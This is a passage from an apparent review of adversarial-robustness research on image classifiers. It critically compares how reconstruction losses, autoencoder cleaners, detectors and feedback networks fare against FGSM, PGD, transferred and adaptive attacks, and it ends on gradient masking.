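The form of the loss may be part of the reason. Duan and colleagues do not square the reconstruction error, so its gradient with respect to the reconstructed pixels has length 1 however small the error is. The gradient of a squared error shrinks with the error. For a digit reconstructed with an error of 0.1 at every pixel and λ = 4, the gradient has length 0.03 if the squared error is averaged over pixels and 22 if it is summed. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they averaged or summed the squared error, so the reconstruction loss may have influenced their encoder much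 less than it did Duan and colleagues', or much more.

FGSM also overstates the regularised network's robustness. Duan and colleagues ran BIM on MNIST with two or three steps and budgets from 0.01 to 0.05. With three steps at ε = 0.05, BIM fooled the baseline 88.3% of the time and the regularised network 34.7% of the time, which is still a large gain. But an image within 0.05 of the original is also within 0.3 of it, so the strongest possible attack on the regularised network at ε = 0.3 must succeed at least 34.7% of the time, more than twice the 16.2% that FGSM achieved. At the smallest budget, 0.01, BIM fooled the regularised network slightly more often than the baseline, 10.3% of the time compared with 7.8%.

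For their second dataset, Duan and colleagues randomly chose 50 people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. Adding the reconstruction loss raised clean test accuracy from 74.2% to 79.8%, although the networks with and without it both fitted the training images almost perfectly. At ε = 0.05, the loss reduced the success rate of FGSM from 82.2% to 38.9% and that of BIM from 99.6% to 60.7%.

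The FaceScrub rates seem to follow a different convention from the MNIST ones. At ε = 0.01, FGSM's success rate against the regularised network is 19.9%, which is lower than the network's 20.2% error rate on clean images. Unless the attack corrected some mistakes, the success rate must exclude images that the network misclassified from the start. If so, the robust accuracies are about 64% with reconstruction and 31% without.

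On CIFAR-10, the gain was smaller and disappeared as the attack got stronger. The baseline was a 110-layer ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Clean error barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.2%. FGSM's success rate fell from 29.5% to 19.0% at ε = 0.1 and from 59.3% to 44.4% at ε = 0.5. The results with three steps of BIM were as follows.

| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
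|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 47.4% | 70.6% | 83.3% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| ResNet with the decoder | 34.6% | 62.6% | 78.3% | 85.1% | 89.2% |

The advantage shrinks from 12.8 points to 1.6. Random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so after only three steps at ε = 0.5, both networks do about as well as guessing.

To find the source of the robustness, Duan and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. The appearance codes of different digits overlapped even before the attack. The shape codes stayed in separate clusters after FGSM at ε = 0.3, and Duan and colleagues infer that the classifier relies on the shape codes. The plot is consistent with their inference but adds little independent evidence, because FGSM changed the predicted label of few of these images, and the features that determine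 the labels would therefore be expected to stay separate.

### Gains that come with adversarial training

Several experiments combine a reconstruction loss with training on attacked images. This adversarial training usually has a large effect of its own, so the useful comparison is between adversarially trained networks with and without the reconstruction loss.

Duan and colleagues compared a plain network with a reconstruction-regularised one on MNIST, training both on FGSM images with ε = 0.3. FGSM at the same ε then fooled the plain network 32.9% of the time and the regularised one 15.6% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.55% and 9.49%. They also point out that, at ε = 0.5, their regularised network without adversarial training was fooled less often than the plain network with it (38.5% against 55.4%).

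However, that adversarially trained baseline was weak. Lamb and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network against the same attack, with the same dataset and budget, and it kept 96.36% accuracy, an attack success rate of 3.64%. They also quote an earlier result of 95.60% accuracy. The architectures differ, but a ninefold difference in success rate suggests that Duan and colleagues' adversarial training went badly. A well-trained baseline would probably have beaten their regulariser at ε = 0.3.

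Lamb and colleagues place denoising autoencoders between the hidden layers in Fortified Networks, and they report a more informative breakdown of results. All their versions use adversarial training. The figures below are accuracies under white-box FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 96.36% |
| With autoencoders and the clean reconstruction loss | 96.46% |
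| With the loss for restoring attacked activations as well | 97.69% |
| The same, with a different activation function in the autoencoders | 97.97% |

Adding the autoencoders and training them to restore clean activations raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about ten digits in the test set. Almost all the improvement came with the second loss, which uses attacked images. Training with that loss is a kind of adversarial training, which ordinary reconstruction regularisation does not include.

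Even the full gain is smaller than the gain from a minor change to the activation function. When Lamb and colleagues replaced the standard activation function throughout the network with the "leaky" version, which outputs a small signal for negative inputs instead of zero, adversarial training alone reached 99.2% on this test. This is higher than any Fortified Network in the table. They concluded that their own baselines and earlier published ones had been too weak.

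The gains elsewhere were also modest. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 rose from 96.98% to 98.09%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, it rose from 77.90% to 79.54% under the same attack and ε. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03 rose from 79.34% to 81.80%. These comparisons do not separate the effects of the two reconstruction losses. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their method has improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

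The effect of the reconstruction loss is even harder to isolate in a later design, the classification-autoencoder. In *A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries*, Yu and Gao (2021) train an encoder that outputs 100 numbers for an MNIST digit, ten for each class. A class's score is the sum of its ten numbers. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the digit from only the true class's ten numbers, so this is class-conditional reconstruction without capsules. They define two training losses, one with adversarial training and one without, but do not say which they used for the published results.

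They compare their system with an adversarially trained convolutional network that has a different architecture and more filters. Their table lists how often each attack produces a wrong label. PGD takes steps of 0.01, so ten steps allow a change of up to 0.1 per pixel. JSMA changes a limited number of pixels by any amount.

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Classification-autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
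| PGD, 10 steps | 6% | 3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 15% | 15% |
| PGD, 30 steps | 55% | 22% |
| JSMA, 40 pixels | 55% | 19% |
| JSMA, 80 pixels | 85% | 30% |

The right-hand column describes a system that rebuilds each image from the block of the predicted class and rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Of the clean test digits, it labelled 9,864 correctly and 43 wrongly, and rejected 93. An attack counts as successful only if the system accepts the image and labels it wrongly.

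Yu and Gao's text gives separate results for the encoder and the decoder's check under the ten-step attack. PGD fooled the encoder on about 35% of images. Of 1,000 such images, the decoder's check rejected 733 and let 267 through, so the attack's overall success rate was 35% × 26.7% = 9.35%. Their table gives 3% for the same attack. The rate for the adversarially trained network was 6%, so the full system is less robust than that network by the first figure and more robust by the second. In either case, PGD fooled the encoder alone almost six times as often as the adversarially trained network. Reconstruction regularisation normally keeps only the encoder, so the low numbers in the table are evidence for rejecting suspicious images rather than for the regularisation. Yu and Gao trained no version without the reconstruction loss, so its effect on the encoder is unknown.

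A variant of the system returns every plausible label instead of choosing one. Its lists contained the correct label for at least 96% of attacked images, but they named between three and four digits on average.

### Results against black-box attacks

Only two of these groups ran black-box attacks on a classifier that was itself trained with a reconstruction loss. Kim and colleagues ran transferred attacks on a system in which an autoencoder processes the image before a separate classifier labels it, but not on their joint network. Their λ experiment therefore can't show whether the loss helps more or less against black-box attacks.

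Duan and colleagues tested their MNIST networks with a query attack and a transferred attack. The query attack alters a small group of pixels in each round and keeps the changes that help. After 50 rounds it had fooled the baseline on 57.3% of images and the regularised network on 47.9%. After 150 rounds the figures were 62.5% and 57.8%. The extra rounds halved the gap from 9.4 points to 4.7, so part of the apparent robustness was due to the attack taking longer to succeed.

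Duan and colleagues observed "no noticeable advantage" over the baseline with the transferred attack. They found this unsurprising because adversarial images also transfer between very different kinds of model, including decision trees. They give no figures and describe the surrogate only as a known deep learning model.

In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the decoder helped enormously against white-box FGSM, somewhat against query-based attacks and not noticeably against transferred attacks. Killian and colleagues described the reverse order for capsule networks, where the gain appeared greatest against a transferred attack. The two observations could both be accurate, since the networks and decoders differ and neither paper gives a number for the transferred attack. But they do mean that reconstruction regularisation does not consistently give a larger gain against black-box attacks. Gradient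 masking would also produce a gain that shows up only when the attacker uses the target's own gradients.

Lamb and colleagues' results initially appear to support the capsule claim. Their attacker trained a fully connected surrogate to imitate the target's answers, starting with 150 test images and adding new ones in six rounds. The attacker then generated FGSM perturbations on the surrogate and used them against the target. Under this attack, accuracy on MNIST was 93.83% with adversarial training alone and 97.82% with the full Fortified Network. This gain of about 4 points is more than twice the 1.6 points they found against white-box FGSM.

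But a third network, with the extra layers and neither reconstruction loss, reached 96.98%. The layers alone therefore added 3.15 points, and the two losses together added only 0.84. Against the white-box attack, adding just the second loss had raised accuracy by 1.23 points. With the architecture held constant, then, the losses help no more against the transferred attack than against the white-box one. All these differences are small, and Lamb and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

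### Reconstruction as one of several extra tasks

A reconstruction loss gives the encoder a second task, and perhaps any second task would improve robustness. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, using larger images than the other groups did. Their main tasks included segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and depth estimation (estimating the distance to each point in the scene), but not whole-image classification.

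They offer a theoretical argument for why extra tasks should help. Suppose an attacker tries to raise the average loss of M tasks, whose gradients with respect to the image are r₁, …, r_M. The attacker follows the average gradient R = (r₁ + … + r_M)/M. If the individual gradients are uncorrelated, average out to zero and have the same expected squared length σ², then

E‖R‖² = σ²/M

and the strength of the joint gradient falls in proportion to 1/√M. Positive correlations between tasks weaken the effect. The result applies to an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks at once. An attacker on a reconstruction-regularised classifier cares only about the label and ignores the decoder, so the cancellation never occurs. For that case, Mao and colleagues rely on experiments.

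They trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of city street photographs, with and without a decoder that reconstructed the photograph. They scored each version by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The attacks had a budget of four brightness levels and targeted only the segmentation.

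| Condition | Segmentation only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 48.58 | 49.61 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.79 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 14.76 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 11.22 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 |

Houdini is an attack designed to lower the mIoU score directly. The advantage under attack persists as the number of PGD steps rises from 10 to 100, something the MNIST experiments cannot show. But the advantage is about one point, the same as on clean images, so the decoder may simply have produced a slightly better segmentation network.

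Distance estimation gives somewhat better evidence that reconstruction affects robustness separately from performance on clean images. Adding reconstruction as a second task slightly raised the error on clean images, from 1.799 to 1.823, but reduced the error under 100-step PGD from 10.8 to 9.74. Using segmentation as the second task reduced it to 9.69, so reconstruction had no special advantage in this task.

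Mao and colleagues then trained models on pairs of tasks using Taskonomy, a set of photographs of indoor scenes. They used eleven tasks, including edge detection, surface orientation and reconstruction, and paired each one, as the main task, with each of the other ten. Under 50-step PGD on the main task, adding the second task helped in 90 of the 110 pairs, by 10.23% on average relative to training on the main task alone.

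Reconstruction ranks second of the eleven helper tasks when Mao and colleagues' results are averaged for each helper. It improved nine of the ten main tasks, with a mean gain of 18%, compared with 20% for segmentation and 12% for the third-best helper. Its effect ranged from a loss of 5% on one main task to a gain of 57% on another. Mao and colleagues also chose the helper task's weight, 0.1 or 0.01, according to the tasks involved. Still, this is the broadest comparison of reconstruction with other extra losses under an iterative attack. All the attacks were white-box. The results suggest that reconstruction is a good helper task, but that much of its benefit is common to extra tasks in general.

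### Rotated digits and unfamiliar viewpoints

Some claims that reconstruction improves robustness concern ordinary changes to an image, such as rotation, rather than deliberate attacks. A network may have one kind of robustness without the other, because rotating a digit produces another plausible image of a digit, while an adversarial perturbation is chosen to mislead a particular network.

The capsule study by Gu and colleagues, described earlier, tested ordinary image distortions. Removing class-conditional reconstruction barely changed accuracy on the distorted digits (93.49% without it, 93.55% with it). Other changes had much larger effects, with accuracy falling to 80.49% when the lower capsules stopped sharing their transformation matrices and to 80.42% without the squashing function.

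Plain reconstruction improved the result by 1.6 points, to 95.09%. If Gu and colleagues' error margins (0.56 points with plain reconstruction and 0.46 without reconstruction) are standard deviations over their five runs, the gain is almost five times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. They attribute it to plain reconstruction updating every capsule on every image. But an ordinary convolutional network that averaged its features over the whole image reached 94.11% without reconstruction.

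Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern with smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. They trained networks on photographs from a narrow range of camera directions and tested them on different toys seen from other directions. Reconstruction raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.4%. When both networks also trained on stretched and shifted copies of the images, reconstruction raised accuracy by only half a point, from 84.8% to 85.3%. Adding a penalty for differences between the appearance codes of an original and its copy raised accuracy by another 1.3 points.

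For new camera heights, the reported score rises from 78.8% for the baseline to 85.3%. Other researchers had earlier obtained 82.2% with the same baseline architecture, so about half of the gain may reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

### The gains side by side

The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, or of attacks that failed, except for segmentation, where they are points of mIoU.

| Study | What the comparison isolates | White-box gain | Black-box gain |
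|---|---|---|---|
| Killian and colleagues | Class-conditional reconstruction in a capsule network | Curves only | Curves only; described as the larger gain |
| Kim and colleagues | λ = 4 against λ = 0, MNIST | 11.1 (PGD, ε = 20/255); 0.5 (PGD, ε = 50/255) | No test |
| Duan and colleagues, plain version | Reconstruction loss, MNIST | 52.9 (FGSM, ε = 0.3) | No test |
| Duan and colleagues, full version | Reconstruction and the shape–appearance split | MNIST: 80.5 (FGSM, ε = 0.3); CIFAR-10: 12.8 (BIM, ε = 0.1) and 1.6 (BIM, ε = 0.5) | MNIST: 9.4, then 4.7 (queries); none noticeable (transfer) |
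| Lamb and colleagues, clean loss | Autoencoders and clean reconstruction, on top of adversarial training, MNIST | 0.1 (FGSM, ε = 0.3) | No separate test |
| Lamb and colleagues, both losses | Both reconstruction losses, with the extra layers held constant, MNIST | No matching figure; 1.2 for the second loss alone | 0.8 (transfer) |
| Yu and Gao | Nothing: architecture, rejection and possibly adversarial training also differ | Not attributable | No test |
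| Mao and colleagues | Reconstruction as a second task in segmentation | 1.1 (PGD, 100 steps) | No test |
| Gu and colleagues | Class-conditional reconstruction in a simplified capsule network | No attack; 0.1 on rotated and sheared digits | No test |

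## Decoders that stay in use at test time

A developer who keeps the decoder can use it to clean each image before classification, to flag images that it rebuilds badly, or to send corrections back into the classifier. All three uses change how the system handles an attacked image, so results from these systems cannot show how a reconstruction loss affects a classifier whose decoder is removed after training. In some experiments, the classifier was never trained with a reconstruction loss.

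### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

In addition to varying λ, *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* tests purification. Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional autoencoder to rebuild images and placed it in front of a separate classifier, LeNet-5 for MNIST and VGG16 for CIFAR-10 (both standard convolutional networks). For the white-box attacks, they computed gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together. The autoencoder had little effect on clean accuracy, which rose from 98.23% to 98.33% on MNIST and fell from 89.67% to 88.32% on CIFAR-10.

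They also ran transfer attacks from two kinds of surrogate. The first had a different architecture from the target classifier. An autoencoder never copies its input exactly, so it might blur away a perturbation computed without it. The second kind therefore had the same structure as the target, which apparently means that they attacked the autoencoder-classifier chain using another such chain, and the bare classifier using another bare classifier.

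The table gives accuracy without and then with the autoencoder, in percent, with ε in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset, attack and ε | White-box | Transferred, different surrogate | Transferred, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 20 | 69.94 → 88.98 | 96.53 → 97.07 | 92.46 → 96.24 |
| MNIST, FGSM, 80 | 2.16 → 50.24 | 69.96 → 72.95 | 32.03 → 73.94 |
| MNIST, PGD, 20 | 30.63 → 71.24 | 96.52 → 97.19 | 88.20 → 95.60 |
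| MNIST, PGD, 80 | 0.00 → 2.45 | 65.64 → 81.39 | 1.11 → 71.90 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 5 | 24.51 → 30.47 | 62.07 → 69.49 | 49.62 → 61.63 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 10 | 15.24 → 21.02 | 47.47 → 57.03 | 28.34 → 44.36 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 5 | 2.58 → 5.14 | 62.07 → 69.49 | 42.80 → 66.33 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 10 | 0.19 → 0.55 | 28.56 → 49.45 | 18.28 → 44.91 |

With the different surrogate, the FGSM and PGD figures for CIFAR-10 at five levels are identical, which may be a copying error.

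On CIFAR-10 under PGD at ten levels, the autoencoder adds 0.36 percentage points in the white-box test, 20.9 against attacks transferred from the different surrogate and 26.6 against attacks transferred from the surrogate of the same structure. The white-box gain is tiny because white-box PGD fools both systems on more than 99% of images, which leaves almost no room for a difference between them, whereas the transferred attacks are weaker and leave more.

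On MNIST under FGSM at 20 levels, the order reverses, and the autoencoder adds 19 points in the white-box test but only 0.5 with the different surrogate. This is a ceiling effect. The transferred attack does so little damage that the bare classifier still gets 96.53% right, so the autoencoder could recover at most 1.8 points before reaching its own clean accuracy. Taken alone, the CIFAR-10 row would suggest that autoencoders work best against black-box attacks, the opposite of what the MNIST row suggests.

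Floor and ceiling effects do not explain every result in the table, however. Kim and colleagues point to two tests in which the bare classifier scored about 70%, leaving the autoencoder equal room to help. The autoencoder raised accuracy to 88.98% in the white-box test but only to 72.95% in the transferred one. They suggest that it had shrunk the gradients on MNIST and so hindered the white-box attack. The perturbation budgets also differed, at 20 levels in the white-box test and 80 in the transferred one, and a large perturbation may be harder for the autoencoder to remove however the attacker computed it.

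PGD on MNIST gives a better-matched comparison, with a budget of 80 levels in both the white-box test and the same-structure surrogate test. The bare classifier scores close to zero in both. With the autoencoder, accuracy is 2.45% in the white-box test and 71.90% in the surrogate test. Perturbations computed on one LeNet-5 therefore fooled another almost every time, while those computed on one autoencoder-classifier chain often failed on another. Both tests leave room for a large gain over the bare classifier, but the autoencoder provides one only against the surrogate attack, since the white-box attack also defeats the protected system.

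Kim and colleagues argue from the transferred-attack results that the gains do not come from gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was slightly larger with the autoencoder (0.0069, compared with 0.0059 without it), and white-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are not masked. But the defence is still weak against an attacker with access to the chain. At ten levels, the chain's accuracy under PGD is 0.55% against such an attacker, compared with 45% to 49% against one without access.

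### Cleaning when the attacker ignores the cleaner

Many purification experiments omit a white-box attack on the purifier and classifier together. Instead, the attacker computes a perturbation on the classifier alone, and the defender then cleans the image. This measures whether cleaning disrupts a perturbation designed for the classifier without the purifier.

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*. Their cleaner is a network based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to correct itself. The network first holds the attacked image fixed while its own internal activity settles. It then lets the pixels change, and they drift towards values that reduce the network's total squared prediction error.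 An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The cleaning worked much better against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, than against FGSM, BIM and PGD. Before cleaning, a convolutional network misclassified 73.95% of MNIST images and 99.96% of CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. After cleaning, the rates were 11.60% and 17.48%. Averaged over the other three attacks, the rates fell from 22.41% to 16.46% on MNIST and from 76.13% to 53.23% on CIFAR-10. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the method as ineffective against these three attacks.

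A likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack leaves an image barely across the decision boundary, where almost any further change may push it back. Blurring the attacked images also improved accuracy in their tests, though usually less than the predictive-coding network did.

These figures also depend on the choice of images, all of which the cleaning network could itself classify correctly. Its own test accuracy was 74% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST images that it misclassified, cleaning barely changed the average for FGSM, BIM and PGD (37.12% before and 37.24% after). Ganjidoost and Orchard list their budget as 0.75 without giving a scale. Elsewhere they write a budget as 0.78%, so 0.75 may also be a percentage, or about two brightness levels.

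*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent cleaner for systems that read printed or handwritten characters. Its first stage is an autoencoder with an extra loss meant to preserve how images cluster and connect. A second autoencoder then adjusts the cleaned image to suit the classifier, which stays fixed throughout. An auxiliary module feeds the first autoencoder's internal code into the second. This module is trained in a warm-up phase before the rest of the second autoencoder. The designers tested the cleaner's stages one at a time.

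The table shows the F1 score after each added stage. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters.

| System | MNIST, strong Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.01 | EMNIST, PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.30 | 96.62 | 72.66 |
| First autoencoder | 48.51 | 96.68 | 86.77 |
| Second autoencoder added | 67.93 | 96.93 | 89.51 |
| Auxiliary module added | 72.41 | 97.62 | 82.75 |
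| Warm-up added | 75.15 | 97.62 | 83.79 |

The auxiliary module helped against Carlini–Wagner but lowered the score against PGD on EMNIST by almost seven points. Kumar and colleagues write that the module on its own gave "marginal or inconsistent improvements" because training relied on the cleaned image and largely bypassed the module. They added the warm-up phase to correct this, but the full system still scored below the two autoencoders alone in the EMNIST test. Because the module passes information between autoencoders rather than adding a reconstruction loss, its weak results are little evidence for or against reconstruction regularisation. The MNIST column for PGD also leaves little room for improvement, because the budget of 0.01 is a thirtieth of the usual one and the undefended classifier already scores 96.62.

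### What adaptive attacks did to purification

In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account. If the cleaner is an ordinary autoencoder, the attacker can differentiate through the cleaner and classifier together, as Kim and colleagues did. Two other techniques work when the cleaner has no usable gradient. If a step is not differentiable, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them.

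These techniques defeated many of the early defences. In their review of the field, Kumar and colleagues report that several defences relying on random transformations fell to almost 0% accuracy once attackers averaged over the randomness. They also report that small changes under a different norm, the sum of absolute pixel changes, could get past earlier autoencoder-based cleaners. They claim that their own system still supports robust predictions under both kinds of adaptive attack.

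Many of the defeated defences used random resizing or similar operations instead of a learned decoder, so the earlier failures do not prove that every cleaner must fail. Still, because of those failures, a result such as the 17.48% error rate after predictive-coding cleaning should be treated as evidence about an uninformed attacker. The white-box column of Kim and colleagues' table shows what an informed attacker can do against a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10.

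### Flagging images that rebuild badly

A decoder can also flag suspicious inputs without changing their classification. The detector of Frosst and colleagues uses a class-conditional decoder, which tends to reconstruct the wrong digit when the predicted class is wrong. They measured the reconstruction error as a Euclidean distance and set the detection threshold so that 95% of clean validation images passed.

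They also applied the method to convolutional networks, with class-conditional reconstruction in one version and plain reconstruction in the other. Their first tests used FGSM perturbations transferred from a convolutional surrogate without a decoder, and white-box BIM. They plotted the detection rates but did not tabulate them.

Qin and colleagues tested the same three designs more fully and published numbers. Their main measure is the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that the network both misclassifies and fails to flag. The rate can be low because the detector works or because the attack seldom changes the label.

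They also built an attack that takes the detector into account by searching for an image that the network misclassifies but the decoder can still rebuild with a small error. The undetected rates below are for attacks that accept any wrong label, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, class-conditional decoder | Convolutional, plain decoder |
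|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| SVHN, PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| MNIST, detector-aware | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, detector-aware | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, detector-aware | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, detector-aware, transferred | 2.4% | 24.9% | 8.9% |

The detector catches every ordinary PGD attack on MNIST but misses most of them on SVHN. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of Euclidean distance, which matches visual similarity less well for colour photographs than for MNIST digits. When the attack also keeps the reconstruction error low, the detector provides almost no protection on SVHN with any of the networks.

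The undetected rate drops sharply when the detector-aware attack is transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. On MNIST it falls from 37.9% to 2.4% for the capsule network, from 87.7% to 24.9% for the class-conditional convolutional network and from 70.5% to 8.9% for the plain convolutional network. Detection explains only part of the fall, since the transferred attack changed the capsule network's label on just about a tenth of the images. As with transferred PGD, the comparison did not include a network trained without a decoder.

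Qin and colleagues saw a similar drop for a capsule network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and concluded that capsule networks greatly reduce the threat from black-box attacks. But they plotted the transferred attack only for the capsule network. Attacks usually weaken when transferred between separately trained networks, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to capsules without a convolutional network for comparison.

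They also conclude that class-conditional reconstruction improves detection, but the evidence is mixed. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the class-conditional convolutional network has slightly lower undetected rates than the plain one under the detector-aware attack. On MNIST, its undetected rate is 17 points higher in the white-box test and 16 points higher under transfer. When the attacker must produce a particular wrong label, its white-box rate on MNIST is slightly lower than the plain network's, at 68.1% against 71.2%.

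An undetected image may not always be a failure. Frosst and colleagues noticed that many images that fooled both the capsule network and its detector looked like the attacker's chosen digit, and Qin and colleagues found the same on SVHN. If people would also read an altered image as the chosen digit, the network is arguably right to do so. Such images were rare for the convolutional networks. Both groups show randomly chosen examples, but neither counts how many undetected images resembled the chosen digit, so the table cannot be corrected for them.

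Qin and colleagues' tests on damaged MNIST digits show that a less robust network can be much better at detecting its own errors. When the contrast was strongly altered, the capsule network misclassified 92.0% of images, compared with 73.4% for the plain convolutional network. But the capsule network flagged practically all of its errors, while the convolutional network misclassified 49.4% of images without flagging them.

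The method is also hard to extend to ordinary photographs. The background in a photograph of a dog has little to do with dogs, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the entire picture from features for one class "seems misguided" in such cases.

### Feeding the reconstruction back into recognition

In feedback networks, the decoder's output changes the features that the classifier is using. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, call their version CNN-F. An ordinary forward pass first produces scores for the classes. A feedback path then works backwards from these scores to generate an estimate g of the features in an early layer. The network moves its actual features h part of the way towards the estimate,

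hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η · (gₜ₊₁ − hₜ)

where η is a step size, and classifies again. Training combines the classification loss with losses for reconstructing the early features and those in between, at every pass through the loop.

On Fashion-MNIST, CNN-F trained only on clean images was more accurate than a plain convolutional network under both FGSM and 40-step PGD, averaged over five training runs. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of passes without retraining and found that further passes corrected some wrong predictions. At least part of the benefit therefore came from using the feedback at test time, not only from training with it.

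CNN-F can take its answer from the last pass or average the scores from all passes. The attacker can target the output of the first pass or of the entire loop. One of the attacks, SPSA, is a query attack that estimates gradients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. The published figures are for networks that also had adversarial training.

| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, averaged |
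|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD on the entire loop | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA on the entire loop | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transferred from the plain network | no test | 66.19% | 67.09% |

Huang and colleagues compare each network's lowest score, and CNN-F leads by 6.6 points (48.90% against 42.31%). On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, its lead on the same measure is at most 2.5 points. Using the lowest scores favours CNN-F, which faced more attacks than the plain network, because a strict count would include an image only if CNN-F withstood every attack on it.

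The PGD results for the full loop also suggest that the attack was not working properly. It could use everything the first-pass attack used and more, yet it lowered accuracy less, especially when CNN-F averaged its scores. Huang and colleagues explain that the attack has to approximate operations that lack a proper gradient and differentiate through a very deep network. A better attack on the loop could therefore push accuracy below 48.9%.

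SPSA avoids the gradient problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Against the full loop, it reduced CNN-F's accuracy to 51.46%, 15 points below the plain network's under the same attack. So the feedback made the network easier to fool for an attacker limited to such queries. The transferred attack does not help settle the black-box question, because Huang and colleagues computed it on the plain network and list no comparable score for the plain network.

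The lead under PGD cannot be credited to the feedback alone either, because Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F to classify both clean and attacked images. They also added a loss that pulled the features generated for an attacked image towards those of the clean image.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, separated feedback from training more cleanly. They took two networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and froze all the weights. They then trained decoders to predict the activity of each block of layers from the block above, using clean images. When the system runs, every block n repeatedly updates its activity e:

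eₙ(t+1) = β · Fₙ(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇rₙ₋₁(t)

Fₙ is the block's ordinary forward computation, dₙ is the prediction from the block above, and rₙ₋₁ is the squared error in predicting the block below. Here λ is the weight on the feedback, not the reconstruction weight of a training loss. In the adversarial tests, β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01. Each update is therefore mostly the normal forward signal, with a small adjustment towards the decoders' predictions.

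Before the first update, the system gives the same answers as the original network. Any later change in robustness must come from the feedback, because the classifier's weights were never trained with a reconstruction loss. Reconstruction regularisation, by contrast, uses that loss to train the classifier's weights and does not need the decoder at test time.

Choksi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, using BIM with an ℓ∞ budget and PGD with an ℓ2 budget. On 100 images, they also used HopSkipJump, a query attack that needs only the final label. For both networks, the success rate fell on average as the number of updates grew, with reversals at some budgets, but an attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. Choksi and colleagues describe the networks as still far from the best defences.

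These tests used only images that the system classified correctly at every update, so the plots don't show any accuracy lost on clean images because of the feedback. For one of the networks, EfficientNetB0, 15 updates lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.29% to 75.35%. The same updates raised its accuracy under very strong random noise from 17.03% to 23.59%, but lowered it slightly under moderate noise, from 57.66% to 56.24%.

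## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Many of the largest gains reported so far were measured against FGSM or a few steps of BIM. High accuracy under such an attack can mean that few adversarial inputs exist within the perturbation budget, or that the attack missed them. To tell which, a tester has to run stronger attacks and check whether the network's gradients mislead the attack.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

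*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. In other words, some change δ within the budget makes the classifier wrong, but an attack that follows ∇ₓL from the original image does not find it.

Suppose the loss rises slightly as an image gets darker, but dips and then climbs steeply as it gets brighter. FGSM darkens the image and the network still classifies it correctly, although a brighter image within the same budget would have fooled it. PGD also fails if it starts at the original image. It can succeed from a random starting point beyond the dip, as can a query attack that tries brightening the image.

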